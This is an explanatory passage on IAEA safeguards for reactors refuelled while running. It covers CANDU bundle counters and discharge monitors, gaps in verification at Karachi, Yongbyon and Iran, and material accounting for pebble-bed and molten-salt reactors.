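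*Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) reports a trial of a counter meant for 600-megawatt plants. Allen and Stirling expected the IAEA to use the counter to establish how much irradiated fuel was in the pool. The trial used a simulator that imitated the transfer of fuel to the pool. The prototype had four Geiger counters at chosen points, and a microprocessor worked out bundle movements from their signals. The prototype printed a log like the ones the IAEA would later receive. Allen and Stirling used the results to discuss the detection limits the IAEA could expect.

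The next difficulty was installing counters in stations that had not been designed for them. Ironside and Gordon (1985), in *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B*, described the first time the IAEA did this at a multi-unit CANDU station. The plant was close to starting up, and the IAEA, AECL, the utility, contractors and the regulator had to agree on the work and fit it around the start-up schedule. They succeeded, and by 1987 the IAEA had counters at most CANDU reactors.

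A bundle counter registers only the fuel that passes through it, so the IAEA also wanted to count fuel at the reactor face. The standard approach used cameras, seals and short-notice inspections, all of which took a lot of staff time at a station with several reactors. In the summer of 1987, A. C. Monticone of the IAEA and a colleague from Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a radiation detector at Unit 3 of the Bruce A station. They published the results as *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990).

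At Bruce, a trolley carries the fuelling machine through a tunnel between the reactors and a central storage area. The team mounted the detectors on this trolley, beside the machine, rather than in the vault. The main detectors contained beryllium or deuterium, which release neutrons when struck by sufficiently energetic gamma rays, and small fission chambers counted the neutrons. The many weaker gamma rays that would have overwhelmed an ordinary detector therefore did not register. The team also used ionisation chambers, which respond to gamma radiation in general. The electronics travelled on the trolley too, inside a lead shield weighing nearly 1.4 tonnes.

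The detectors ran unattended for five weeks and took a reading about every ten seconds. A laptop in the control room stored the data on floppy disks, filling about one disk a day.

The operator at Bruce pushed bundles out in pairs, and each push produced a clear peak. In one refuelling session, the beryllium detector recorded eight pushes from three tubes, the first two of which were about 11 to 15 metres away. The second peak came nine minutes after the first and was higher because those bundles had been closer to the centre of the core. Across the detectors, the peaks were three to nine times as high as the surrounding signal. The team could also see the machine replacing plugs, moving between tubes and delivering fuel to storage, and could follow the fuel for at least five to seven hours after the first push.

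The researchers measured how quickly the signal faded while the fuel was stationary, to rule out other sources of radiation. They found three half-lives of about 75 minutes, 16 minutes, and 52 seconds. These matched radiation from fuel and were far too short for the caesium or cobalt that might have contaminated the plant.

The test had limits, several of which the team pointed out. The shielded ionisation chamber recorded the movements of the machine but not the pushes themselves. The detectors picked up many but not all of the pushes on the opposite face of the reactor, and those signals were only slightly above the background. The researchers also could not show that the neutrons came only from gamma rays striking the detectors, since the vault contained other neutrons.

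The team needed the operator's help to interpret some of the data. One large signal, for example, came from the loaded fuelling machine as it was lowered onto the trolley, within a few metres of the detectors. Because the trial was cooperative, the team could ask the staff. An inspector at a plant under suspicion would need to know the normal pattern already, or have other instruments to check the operator's explanation.

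By 1998 the IAEA was describing the signals from discharge monitors as strong, unambiguous and suitable for simple analysis, but this did not prove true at every plant. Some CANDUs use a fuel separator, which divides the string of bundles as it leaves the tube, and the resulting signal is hard to convert into a bundle count. *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, 2021) describes the solution IAEA staff developed.

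The IAEA already had software that recognised the shape of a discharge in the monitor's data, and a newer package that combined the monitor's results with those of the bundle counter. The newer package did not work well at plants with separators because it could not get a reliable count from the monitor. Alessandrello and colleagues extracted features from the raw neutron and gamma counts and tried three machine-learning methods on them. A recurrent neural network, which processes a signal in sequence, gave good results but needed a lot of computing power and was awkward to build into the software. Decision trees, which sort signals through a series of yes-or-no tests, and random forests, which combine many such trees, did as well or better.

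They chose a single decision tree, which was easy to interpret and to translate into any programming language. They reported a gain in counting efficiency of more than 20 per cent over traditional algorithms, but that figure does not give the share of bundles the software still gets wrong. A simple method is sensible here because an inspector who challenges an operator over a missing bundle needs to be able to explain how the software arrived at its count.

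### Continuous records, occasional review

The instruments at a CANDU record continuously, whether or not an IAEA inspector is in the country, and someone examines the stored data later. In the schedule that Whitlock set out in 2007, inspectors checked spent fuel every quarter, in line with the three-month goal, and carried out a full inventory of fresh and spent fuel once a year.

The annual inventory is still needed because a count of the accessible fuel can expose an error that the instruments have carried forward for months. Inspectors check the fresh bundles much as they check fresh assemblies at a light-water reactor. In the pool, they can check the seals on the stacks and compare the total number of bundles with the number that passed the counter.

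Delayed review works only if the recording has no gaps. If a detector that stores its data on site fails the day after a visit, the IAEA may not find out until the next visit, when it is too late to recover what the detector missed. Sending the data to the IAEA electronically saves a journey and gives inspectors a chance to notice and repair the fault sooner, though no one is necessarily looking at the data when a bundle moves.

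### Remote data and random inspections in Canada

Canada has gone further than most countries in replacing scheduled visits with remote data and surprise inspections. In 2005 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in Canada remained in peaceful activities. This allowed the agency to treat the country's nuclear industry as a whole, with fewer routine inspections and more random ones.

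Random inspections work only if the IAEA knows what should be at a site on any given day. *Canada's Implementation Practices in Provision of Information to the IAEA* (Maxwell, 2014) reports that Canadian operators therefore began sending weekly and monthly notices of planned activities, along with near-real-time accounting reports. The volume of information rose at first, but the IAEA, the CNSC and the operators reduced it as they gained experience.

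Some of the data go straight from the plant to an electronic mailbox at the IAEA. An operator who has sent a declaration cannot change it when an inspector arrives, and does not know beforehand which declarations the inspector will check. The IAEA also keeps inspectors at a regional office in Toronto, so they can reach the Ontario stations without flying from Vienna, which would alert the operators that they were coming.

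Random inspections can deter an operator even if inspectors do not attend every transfer of fuel. If they attend one transfer in ten, chosen at random, an operator who falsifies a single transfer has a 10 per cent chance of meeting an inspector, while one who falsifies ten has a chance of about 65 per cent. Random inspections are therefore better at catching a diversion spread over many transfers than one done in a single transfer. Moving 100–120 bundles out of a CANDU core takes between 13 and 30 normal refuelling visits, so a state could not easily do it in one.

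Burton (2014), in *A Canadian Perspective on the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, reported that the IAEA's annual field effort in Canada had fallen by 70 per cent without any loss of effectiveness. Burton worked for the CNSC, which strongly supported the new approach. The figure covers the whole country, including fuel factories and research sites, and reflects the IAEA's broader confidence in Canada as well as the use of remote equipment, so the reduction can't be attributed to putting bundle counters online alone.

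Even after the reduction, Canada accounted for more than 6 per cent of the days IAEA inspectors spent on inspections in 2013, according to Burton. Kent (2024) reported in *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* that a decade later Canada still received the third most inspection effort of any state. Canada has a large nuclear industry, so the refuelling of its reactors explains only part of this. But Whitlock and Trask (2011) wrote in *Operational Transparency* that the IAEA spends more on safeguarding CANDUs than on other designs, because fuel moves every day and operators transfer spent fuel to dry storage more often. They also noted that the IAEA had access to the plants' own operating data but used it only to investigate anomalies.

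The IAEA now hopes to save more on the transfers to dry storage. Kanasewich, who directs the CNSC's international safeguards division, said there are about 30 unannounced inspections a year for these transfers. Partly to reduce that number, the IAEA is installing more cameras and unattended monitors at all of Canada's operating CANDU stations. The CNSC expects the project to take five years and cost several million dollars.

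Much of that cost comes from fitting equipment into old plants. Canada's CANDUs started up between 1971 and 1993, and their designs changed over that time, so the IAEA cannot use the same plan at every site. At each one, the IAEA, the CNSC and the operator first have to agree on what equipment is needed, then show that it won't interfere with the reactor's safe operation and negotiate who pays for the alterations.

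## When the record was missing or broken: Karachi, Yongbyon and Iran

The IAEA can account for the fuel in a CANDU reactor only if its counters and cameras were working when the fuel moved. At two power plants in the early 1980s, its monitoring was not good enough, and it declined to say whether all the fuel had stayed in peaceful use. In 1994, North Korea unloaded a reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how it had used the reactor in earlier years. Iran ended part of the IAEA's monitoring in 2021, and since June 2025 the agency has been unable to check the country's stock of enriched uranium. In each case, inspectors could recover some of the lost knowledge, but only about things that still existed in a form they could measure.

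### Karachi, 1981–1983: no anomaly and no conclusion

The IAEA reported in *The Annual Report for 1982* (1983) that it had detected no anomaly that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material or the misuse of a plant. The agency considered it reasonable to conclude that the safeguarded material had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for, except in two cases where it was "unable to draw conclusions".

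The first statement had no exceptions, so it covered those two cases. Finding no anomaly is good evidence that no fuel is missing when a plant has a reliable counter, but if nobody has counted the fuel, inspectors may find no anomaly even if fuel is missing. In the two cases, the IAEA had no evidence of diversion, but it also had too little evidence to rule it out.

The agency did not name the plants. Tempus, who headed its safeguards department at the time, described them in *Progress in safeguards* as two power plants and reported that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about them for part of 1983 either. Historians usually identify one of them as the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), a small CANDU that Canada supplied to Pakistan and that started up in the early 1970s.

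The other is harder to identify. In 1982 the IAEA was negotiating with two states over better safeguards at three reactors. These may have been KANUPP's single reactor and the two CANDU-type reactors under safeguards at India's Rajasthan station, but the matching count does not prove it.

The CIA was writing about Karachi by August 1981. Its *Warning Report-Nuclear Proliferation* (1981) responded to an IAEA report that Pakistan had "diverted" plutonium from the plant, according to a summary by the Wilson Center, the research institute that published the document. The IAEA's public findings do not support the word "diverted". The agency stated that it had detected no sign of diversion in 1982 "as in previous years", which include 1981.

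### Why Karachi became hard to check

While Canada supplied all of Pakistan's fuel bundles, the IAEA could learn from Canada how many had arrived, and the bundles in the fresh-fuel store, the core and the pool had to add up to that number. Canada stopped supplying fuel and spare parts in 1976, after Pakistan refused to accept wider safeguards, and by 1980 Pakistan was making its own bundles. Pakistan's safeguards agreement was item-specific and did not cover the new fuel factory, so the IAEA lost its independent figure for how much fuel was available.

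An operator in that position could irradiate undeclared bundles without changing the count of declared ones, so the IAEA needed to count the bundles that came out of the reactor. The IAEA did not publish a list of the equipment missing at Karachi, but the reactor most likely lacked the bundle counters and better surveillance that the agency was then installing at other reactors of this kind.

In the same annual report, the IAEA said it had finished installing such equipment at three reactors refuelled while running. The dates suggest that these were not the three reactors under negotiation. Tempus wrote that the remedies at the two problem plants took effect in the first half of 1983. In 1982 the agency was also installing equipment designed for 600-megawatt CANDUs, several of which were then being finished in Canada, South Korea and Argentina.

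Pakistan denied diverting anything and maintained that it was meeting its obligations. The IAEA needed the agreement of the states concerned before it could introduce the new measures. Tempus listed slow agreement on such measures among the main reasons the IAEA fell short of its inspection goals, along with failed instruments and too few inspectors. The dispute ended when both states accepted the measures the IAEA judged necessary.

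The agency missed its own goals at most plants in those years but still drew conclusions. According to Tempus, it fully attained them at only 46 per cent of the facilities it inspected in 1983, up from 17 per cent in 1978. Tempus argued that temporarily missing a timeliness goal did not invalidate the year-end conclusion, because inspectors could still check the material later. In 1983 inspectors found more than 420 discrepancies or anomalies, mostly minor, and explained all but one.

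Automatic surveillance equipment was also much less reliable than it later became. Its failure rate fell from 9 per cent in 1981 to 3.6 per cent in 1983. If that rate is the chance that a camera fails between two visits, then in 1981 a plant with one camera would have lost its record about one time in 11. With two cameras that failed independently, it would have lost both records about one time in 120.

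### What the new equipment could not recover

By August 1983, the IAEA considered that it could again verify both plants effectively, but it did not say that it had reconstructed what happened during the months it had missed.

Some evidence from those months was still in the storage pool. Inspectors could check the spent bundles there, as they do at an annual inventory, and compare the bundles' irradiation with the heat the reactor had produced. Undeclared bundles would have supplied part of that heat, so the declared ones would show slightly too little irradiation. But the shortfall would be spread over thousands of bundles, and the heat figures came from the operator. A state that had irradiated a modest number of extra bundles and removed them would have left very little evidence.

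The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) cites estimates from August 1979 that Pakistan would need six to ten years to produce weapons-grade plutonium, although it already had a laboratory that could separate small amounts. The expected delay made the gap less urgent, but spent fuel keeps its plutonium for thousands of years, so a state can remove the fuel long before it can process it.

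### Yongbyon: a reactor with an unknown past

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon is cooled by gas and built around a stack of graphite. It started up in 1986 and held about 8,000 rods of natural uranium metal. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992, so the reactor ran for about six years without inspectors.

North Korea then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged rods. Inspectors took samples, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The dating relied on the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Inspectors could tell from the samples that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared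 plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The answer depended largely on what had happened in 1989, when the reactor was idle for two or three months. North Korea said it had replaced only a few damaged rods. If it had replaced the whole core, the fuel it removed would have contained roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, by most outside estimates. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from plutonium separation. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

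### Why it mattered where each rod had been

In 1994 the reactor was due for new fuel, which gave the IAEA a second way to find out. Fission produces caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years and gives off a gamma ray that is easy to measure. The amount in a rod shows how much fission has taken place in it. If the rods had been in the core since 1986, they should contain much more caesium than if they had been loaded in 1989.

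The difficulty is that rods near the centre of a core receive more neutrons than those near the edge. Suppose, for illustration, that a central rod gains 100 units of caesium a year and an edge rod 50. The table shows what inspectors would measure in 1994.

| When the rod went in | Rod from the centre | Rod from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 800 | 400 |
| 1989 | 500 | 250 |

A rod that measured 400 units could have spent eight years at the edge, or five years nearer the centre in a position that gained 80 units a year. Inspectors who knew the rod's position could tell which.

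Measuring all 8,000 rods without knowing their positions would have given inspectors only limited evidence of whether North Korea had replaced the fuel. North Korea could have run a new core at higher power after 1989, so that its rods came to contain what an older core's would have. It could also have replaced only part of the core. With known positions, inspectors could have looked for abrupt differences in irradiation between neighbouring channels, which would suggest that someone had changed the fuel in one of them, but mixing the rods would erase that pattern.

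The IAEA therefore wanted to choose about 300 rods, less than 4 per cent of the core, from particular positions as they came out, and keep them apart under its control. It could measure them later, because the caesium would last for decades, but at the time of unloading it needed a trustworthy record of where each rod had been.

### A shutdown the inspectors could not use

North Korea told the IAEA in April 1994 that it intended to refuel its Yongbyon reactor but would not let inspectors select and set aside fuel rods. It argued that its suspended withdrawal from the NPT gave it a "unique status", so that it had to let the IAEA confirm that it was not currently diverting fuel but did not have to help the agency investigate the past.

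The operator began unloading fuel in May without the arrangements the IAEA had asked for. Inspectors arrived later that month and found the work under way. Talks in Pyongyang failed, and the operator kept unloading so fast that the measurement would become impossible within days. North Korea proposed its own method for working out later where the fuel had been in the reactor, but the IAEA judged it inadequate. On 2 June Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the United Nations that the IAEA could no longer establish with enough confidence whether North Korea had diverted fuel from the reactor in earlier years.

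The IAEA could still track the fuel now coming out, because inspectors could see the rods in the storage pool and keep them under surveillance. This was a considerable achievement, since the rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or three to four significant quantities. But while the shutdown had given the IAEA physical access to the fuel, the agency did not control how, or in what order, the operator removed it, and the investigation of the past depended on that control.

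At a light-water reactor, inspectors can usually return to the core or the spent-fuel pool and reread the serial numbers on the fuel assemblies. At Yongbyon, only the arrangement of the core and the operator's records showed where each fuel rod had been. The operator destroyed the arrangement by unloading the core, and the IAEA had no independent way to check the records.

### Other evidence at Yongbyon, and its price

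The waste from plutonium separation was one remaining source of evidence. Samples could show how irradiated the original fuel had been, and the volume and composition of the waste could help inspectors estimate how much fuel North Korea had processed. But the inspectors still needed access to the two sites that North Korea had refused to open.

The graphite was another, because it contains traces of boron and other elements, and neutrons gradually change the proportions of their isotopes. From small samples, a laboratory can estimate how many neutrons have passed through the graphite in total, and from that how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed this method and tried it on a retired British reactor. Subtracting the plutonium in the declared fuel would leave the amount unaccounted for.

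The subtraction works best early in a reactor's life. If the reactor had made 40 kg in total and the estimate was accurate to 5 per cent, the error would be 2 kg, small enough for inspectors to tell whether a whole core was missing. If it had made 100 kg, the error at the same accuracy would be 5 kg. North Korea restarted the reactor in 2003 and has run it for long periods since, so the graphite now holds a combined record of all those years.

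In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the reactor and postponed the investigation. North Korea would receive two light-water reactors, but it had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities before the reactors' key nuclear components arrived. The IAEA estimated that this would take three to four years, even with full cooperation. Before that happened, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced in 2003 that it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods. Reprocessing dissolved the rods, which destroyed any evidence inspectors could still have obtained by examining them individually.

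### Iran: recordings that nobody could watch

The gaps in Iran's record mostly concern enrichment plants and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A new centrifuge contains no nuclear material, so an ordinary safeguards agreement does not let inspectors count how many a state makes. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran allowed the IAEA to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and to track the country's output of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

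In February 2021, Iran stopped applying these extra measures and its additional protocol. The cameras kept running for more than a year, and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, under a temporary arrangement that IAEA (2022) describes. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge. The agency had no current information, but it could hope to fill the gap later, much as it does when it collects months of stored data from an unattended counter.

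The recordings soon had a gap. In June 2021 apparent sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Sawt Beirut, a regional news site, reported that it destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and that its footage was still missing the following January. Iran removed the other three cameras. In January 2022 inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and installed cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan, according to IAEA (2022), but they could not see what those cameras recorded either.

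In June 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran, and Iran had the JCPOA monitoring equipment removed. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that this included 27 cameras, and that about 40 others stayed because Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement required them. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that within three to four weeks the gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to revive the deal, according to the Arms Control Association. Access to recordings had already been a problem, but after the removal there were no recordings of centrifuge production at all.

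### Why the centrifuge count is beyond recovery

Three months later, the IAEA considered how to rebuild a baseline. It would need Iran's production records and the sealed recordings, which covered 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022. It would also have to establish that the recordings were complete and accurate, and take further measures to cover the time since. Even if all this succeeded, the agency expected that "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's declared stocks of centrifuges and heavy water (IAEA, 2022).

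IAEA (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge of the production and inventory of centrifuges, two of their main components (rotors and bellows), heavy water and ore concentrate, and that it "will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

Inspectors could still count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but without an independent total to compare with the count, they could not know whether there were others. A centrifuge that has never held uranium gives off no telltale radiation and fits in an ordinary building. At Karachi, the IAEA faced the same problem with fuel bundles from a factory it could not inspect, although irradiated bundles are much harder to hide.

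### The missing uranium

While the IAEA knew less and less about Iran's centrifuges, it continued to check the country's uranium at the declared enrichment plants. Those checks stopped when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA's last estimate, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. That 440.9 kg would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg, so the baseline was good. The IAEA cannot give any information about the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

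The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. The IAEA told Iran as early as July 2025 that the check was overdue, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By December 2026, nearly 18 months had passed.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA as saying that it could not restore its knowledge of the centrifuges, but that its loss of knowledge about the uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". The uranium can still be found and measured. If Iran presented the containers, inspectors could weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the figures for June 2025. Further enrichment since then would not by itself prevent the comparison, because it only redistributes the uranium-235 between the product and the waste, but inspectors would need to see both.

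The bombing complicates this because some uranium may lie under collapsed tunnels or have escaped from broken containers. If inspectors found less than the baseline, Iran could blame the attacks for the shortage, and the IAEA might have to excavate contaminated sites to check. Longer delays also create more opportunity to move material without leaving a trace.

Satellite images are a weak substitute for inspection. By February 2026, the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the complex because the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying or whether the uranium was still inside.

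### Where Iran stood in late 2026

Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for renewed inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. Inspectors had still returned at least once by late February 2026 to every plant that the June attacks had not affected, except a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and verification stopped.

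Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. Its working reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so regular access to it gives the IAEA no information about the uranium it is most worried about.

The IAEA had also never seen the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

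According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), Iran says it will resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions permit, but refuses to discuss this while the United States threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also wants its information to stay confidential, and objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran's concern about targeting has some basis, because in a full declaration it would tell the IAEA where the surviving uranium is. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account in how it inspects.

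The board met on 19 November without resolving the dispute. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the interruption reversed cause and effect, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

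Re-verification would depend more on Iran's cooperation than on money. The IAEA put the cost of monitoring Iran under the JCPOA and the additional protocol at €10.4 million a year. The agency says it could resume inspections at short notice, but Iran would first have to report on the damaged plants and the material in them, and then give inspectors access to check the report.

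## Pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors: fuel that is hard to count

CANDU bundles move every day, but each one is a solid object that an inspector can find and check in the pool. Two other kinds of reactor that refuel while running do not offer even that. A pebble-bed reactor contains hundreds of thousands of loose fuel balls, none with a serial number, which circulate through the core. In a liquid-fuelled molten-salt reactor, the uranium flows around in a hot liquid and there is nothing to count. (Some designs use molten salt only as a coolant. Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor in the United States is one of them, and its fuel is pebbles.)

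### How measurement error can hide a loss

A plant that handles powders, liquids or gases is a bulk-handling facility, and its operator has to measure the material and do a sum:

**Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

American regulators call the result the inventory difference. It should be exactly zero at an item facility, but it almost never is at a bulk plant, because every term contains a measurement error and some material sticks inside pipes and vessels.

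Suppose a plant handles plutonium and measures each quantity with a standard error of 1 per cent. The numbers here are invented.

| Entry | Measured amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 400 kg | 4.0 kg |
| Receipts | 100 kg | 1.0 kg |
| Shipments | 90 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Closing inventory | 405 kg | 4.05 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 5 kg | 5.8 kg |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the 5.8 kg in the last row. With an error that large, an honest plant would often report a gap of 5 kg. But the same gap could appear if a thief had taken 8 kg, a full significant quantity. The true closing inventory would then be 402 kg instead of 410 kg, and a reading of 405 kg is compatible with either.

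Inspectors could decide to investigate only gaps above 9.6 kg, which would occur in about one in 20 balances even if nothing had been stolen. They would catch an 8 kg theft only about 39 per cent of the time. With errors of 0.1 per cent, the combined error would be about 0.6 kg and the theft would be obvious. But the error grows with the size of the plant, while a significant quantity stays at 8 kg.

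The calculation is even harder for a reactor, because the operator has to add the plutonium produced and subtract the uranium consumed, and both figures normally come from a computer model.

### Pebbles: easy to count, hard to tell apart

A fuel pebble is a graphite ball about 6 cm across that contains roughly 10 grams of nuclear material (Garrett, Garrett and colleagues, 2021, *Advanced Reactor Safeguards*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States). Machines feed pebbles into the core, collect them as they come out, and send them round again until enough of their fuel is used up. In *A Safeguards Perspective on Pebble Bed Modular Reactors (PBMR)* (Méndez Torres, Kim and colleagues, 2023), IAEA staff describe the result as "a sea of unidentifiable pebbles" and consider such a plant closer to a bulk-handling facility than to an ordinary power reactor.

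The small amount of fuel in each pebble helps inspectors. If each pebble holds 10 grams of uranium enriched to 8.5 per cent, a state would need almost 90,000 fresh pebbles to obtain 75 kg of uranium-235, and they would fill more than 10 cubic metres. Garrett and colleagues also estimate that a significant quantity would require tens of thousands of pebbles.

Small counting errors therefore matter much less than at a CANDU station. Germany's THTR-300, a pebble-bed power plant that ran from 1983 to 1989, discharged about 600 pebbles a day at full power, or 219,000 over a full year at that rate. If its counters had missed 1% of them, about 2,200 pebbles a year would have gone uncounted, well short of a significant quantity.

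Mistaking one kind of pebble for another is the greater risk. The first core of the THTR-300 held about 359,000 fuel pebbles, 277,000 plain graphite ones and 37,000 that absorbed neutrons. An operator who replaced a fuel pebble with a graphite one would leave the total unchanged, so inspectors need to know what the pebbles contain as well as how many there are. An operator could also slip in pebbles of natural uranium and remove them after a single pass through the core to obtain plutonium for weapons.

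The German approach, as Garrett and colleagues reconstruct it, dealt with both problems. The IAEA verified fresh fuel at the factory, and the fuel travelled to the reactor in sealed drums that inspectors could treat as single items. Counters registered every pebble entering and leaving the core, and inspectors measured random samples of fresh pebbles. *Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors*, a conference paper on the plan, explains that the building's construction would force all the fuel past the counters.

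The operator used a second, very low-power reactor to sort the pebbles that came out. Each pebble dropped into it disturbed the chain reaction by an amount that depended on the pebble's type and remaining fuel. Garrett and colleagues found no indication of whether inspectors could use these measurements. In the early months, when the operator removed only non-fuel pebbles, an automatic radiation detector checked that no fuel had gone into the waste drums. Later, spent fuel went into drums under video surveillance and electronic seals. Broken pebbles went into a separate sealed barrel.

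#### China's HTR-PM and the American designs

China's HTR-PM, in Shandong province, is the first commercial plant of this kind since the THTR-300. It entered commercial operation in December 2023 and has two reactors, each with more than 400,000 pebbles, according to *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* (2023). The IAEA selected it for safeguards in September 2017 under China's voluntary offer. By then the design was finished and the plant nearly built. *Implementation of Safeguards Measures at the High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Pebble-Bed Module*, by Wang, Doo and colleagues, acknowledges that this made safeguards measures harder to develop and fit, and proposes changes for any version that China exports.

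The accounting resembles Germany's. Fresh and spent pebbles sit in sealed or welded containers with identification numbers, and counters at the inlet and outlet keep a running total for the core. Liu, Xia and colleagues, the plant's designers at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Safeguard challenges and consideration on nuclear safeguards for HTR-PM* that it is hard to trace a pebble through the reactor or measure its history. They argued that the fuel is unattractive for weapons anyway, because the uranium sits inside tiny coated particles that are difficult to reprocess. That makes diversion less useful to a state, but inspectors still have to be able to detect it.

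HTR-PM is also a less demanding test of safeguards than it looks, because China is a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA's work there serves mainly to try out techniques. As of 2021, the agency had not verified an operating pebble-bed reactor in a state without nuclear weapons since the German plants closed.

Dow and X-energy plan to build four pebble-bed reactors in Texas. US material control rules would apply to them, but IAEA safeguards would apply only if the agency selected them under the US voluntary offer. Exported reactors would normally come under IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. Garrett and colleagues note that Oak Ridge National Laboratory's model accounting plan for such reactors, which treats containers as items and counts pebbles in and out, is similar to the IAEA's approach.

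Researchers are still working on a quick way to measure individual pebbles, and in August 2026 the American Nuclear Society (2026) scheduled papers on the problem from Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A pebble fresh from the core gives off so many gamma rays of different energies that the useful ones are hard to pick out. Kolaja, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Burnup Measurement using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors*, studied a curved crystal that would pass only selected energies to the detector. A machine-learning model used the filtered signal to predict how much of a pebble's fuel had been used, with a coefficient of determination as high as 0.995 (1 would be a perfect fit). The signal also varied with the number of passes through the core and the plutonium produced, which could help reveal that someone had withdrawn a pebble early.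 But the spectra were simulated, and a working plant would add dirt, vibration and a queue of other pebbles.

### Molten salt: watching the exits

A liquid-fuelled molten-salt reactor is both a reactor and a bulk-handling facility. The operator can add fresh salt and draw off irradiated salt while the reactor is running, and the amounts of uranium and plutonium in the circuit change constantly. As of 2021, the IAEA had never verified one. Garrett and colleagues could offer only a limited comparison with reprocessing plants, where inspectors track dissolved spent fuel through tanks and pipes.

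In *Control Boundary Analysis for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (2025), Chirayath, DeGuire and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested whether ordinary accounting could work. They simulated four designs, with thermal outputs from 180 to 2,250 megawatts, over four to seven years of operation. They treated the simulated plutonium content as the true value and added random errors to generate the figures an operator might report. In one case, the errors were 8 per cent for computed values and 5 per cent for measured ones. These percentages drew on experience with spent light-water fuel, since nobody has validated the methods on a molten-salt reactor.

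Even errors of a few per cent produced discrepancies of kilograms. Errors of 8 and 5 per cent combine to about 9.4 per cent, so for a core with 85 kg of plutonium, calculation and measurement would typically differ by about 8 kg, a significant quantity, even if none had been stolen. Chirayath and colleagues would reconsider taking an inventory of the core if both errors fell below 1 per cent. They doubted that operators of the first reactors could achieve this, because it is difficult even with light-water fuel.

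Their alternative is to monitor everything that crosses a boundary around the core, ideally one that follows the reactor's shielding, instead of measuring the core's contents. They identified nine kinds of opening, including equipment hatches, the staff airlock, coolant pipes and gas lines. Uranium or plutonium should pass through only three of them: the fresh-fuel feed, the sampling line and the line for removing irradiated salt. Instruments at those three have to distinguish approved transfers from unapproved ones, while any nuclear material detected at the others would be a warning. The equipment could include flow meters, scales, level sensors, radiation detectors and seals. The team's choices for each opening are in an annex that Oak Ridge gives only to approved readers.

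Oak Ridge was still recommending this division in April 2026. *MC&A for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue, 2026) proposed periodic inventories of fresh salt and removed salt, with monitoring for theft at the reactor between them. This resembles sealing a light-water core, except that some of the openings have to stay in use.

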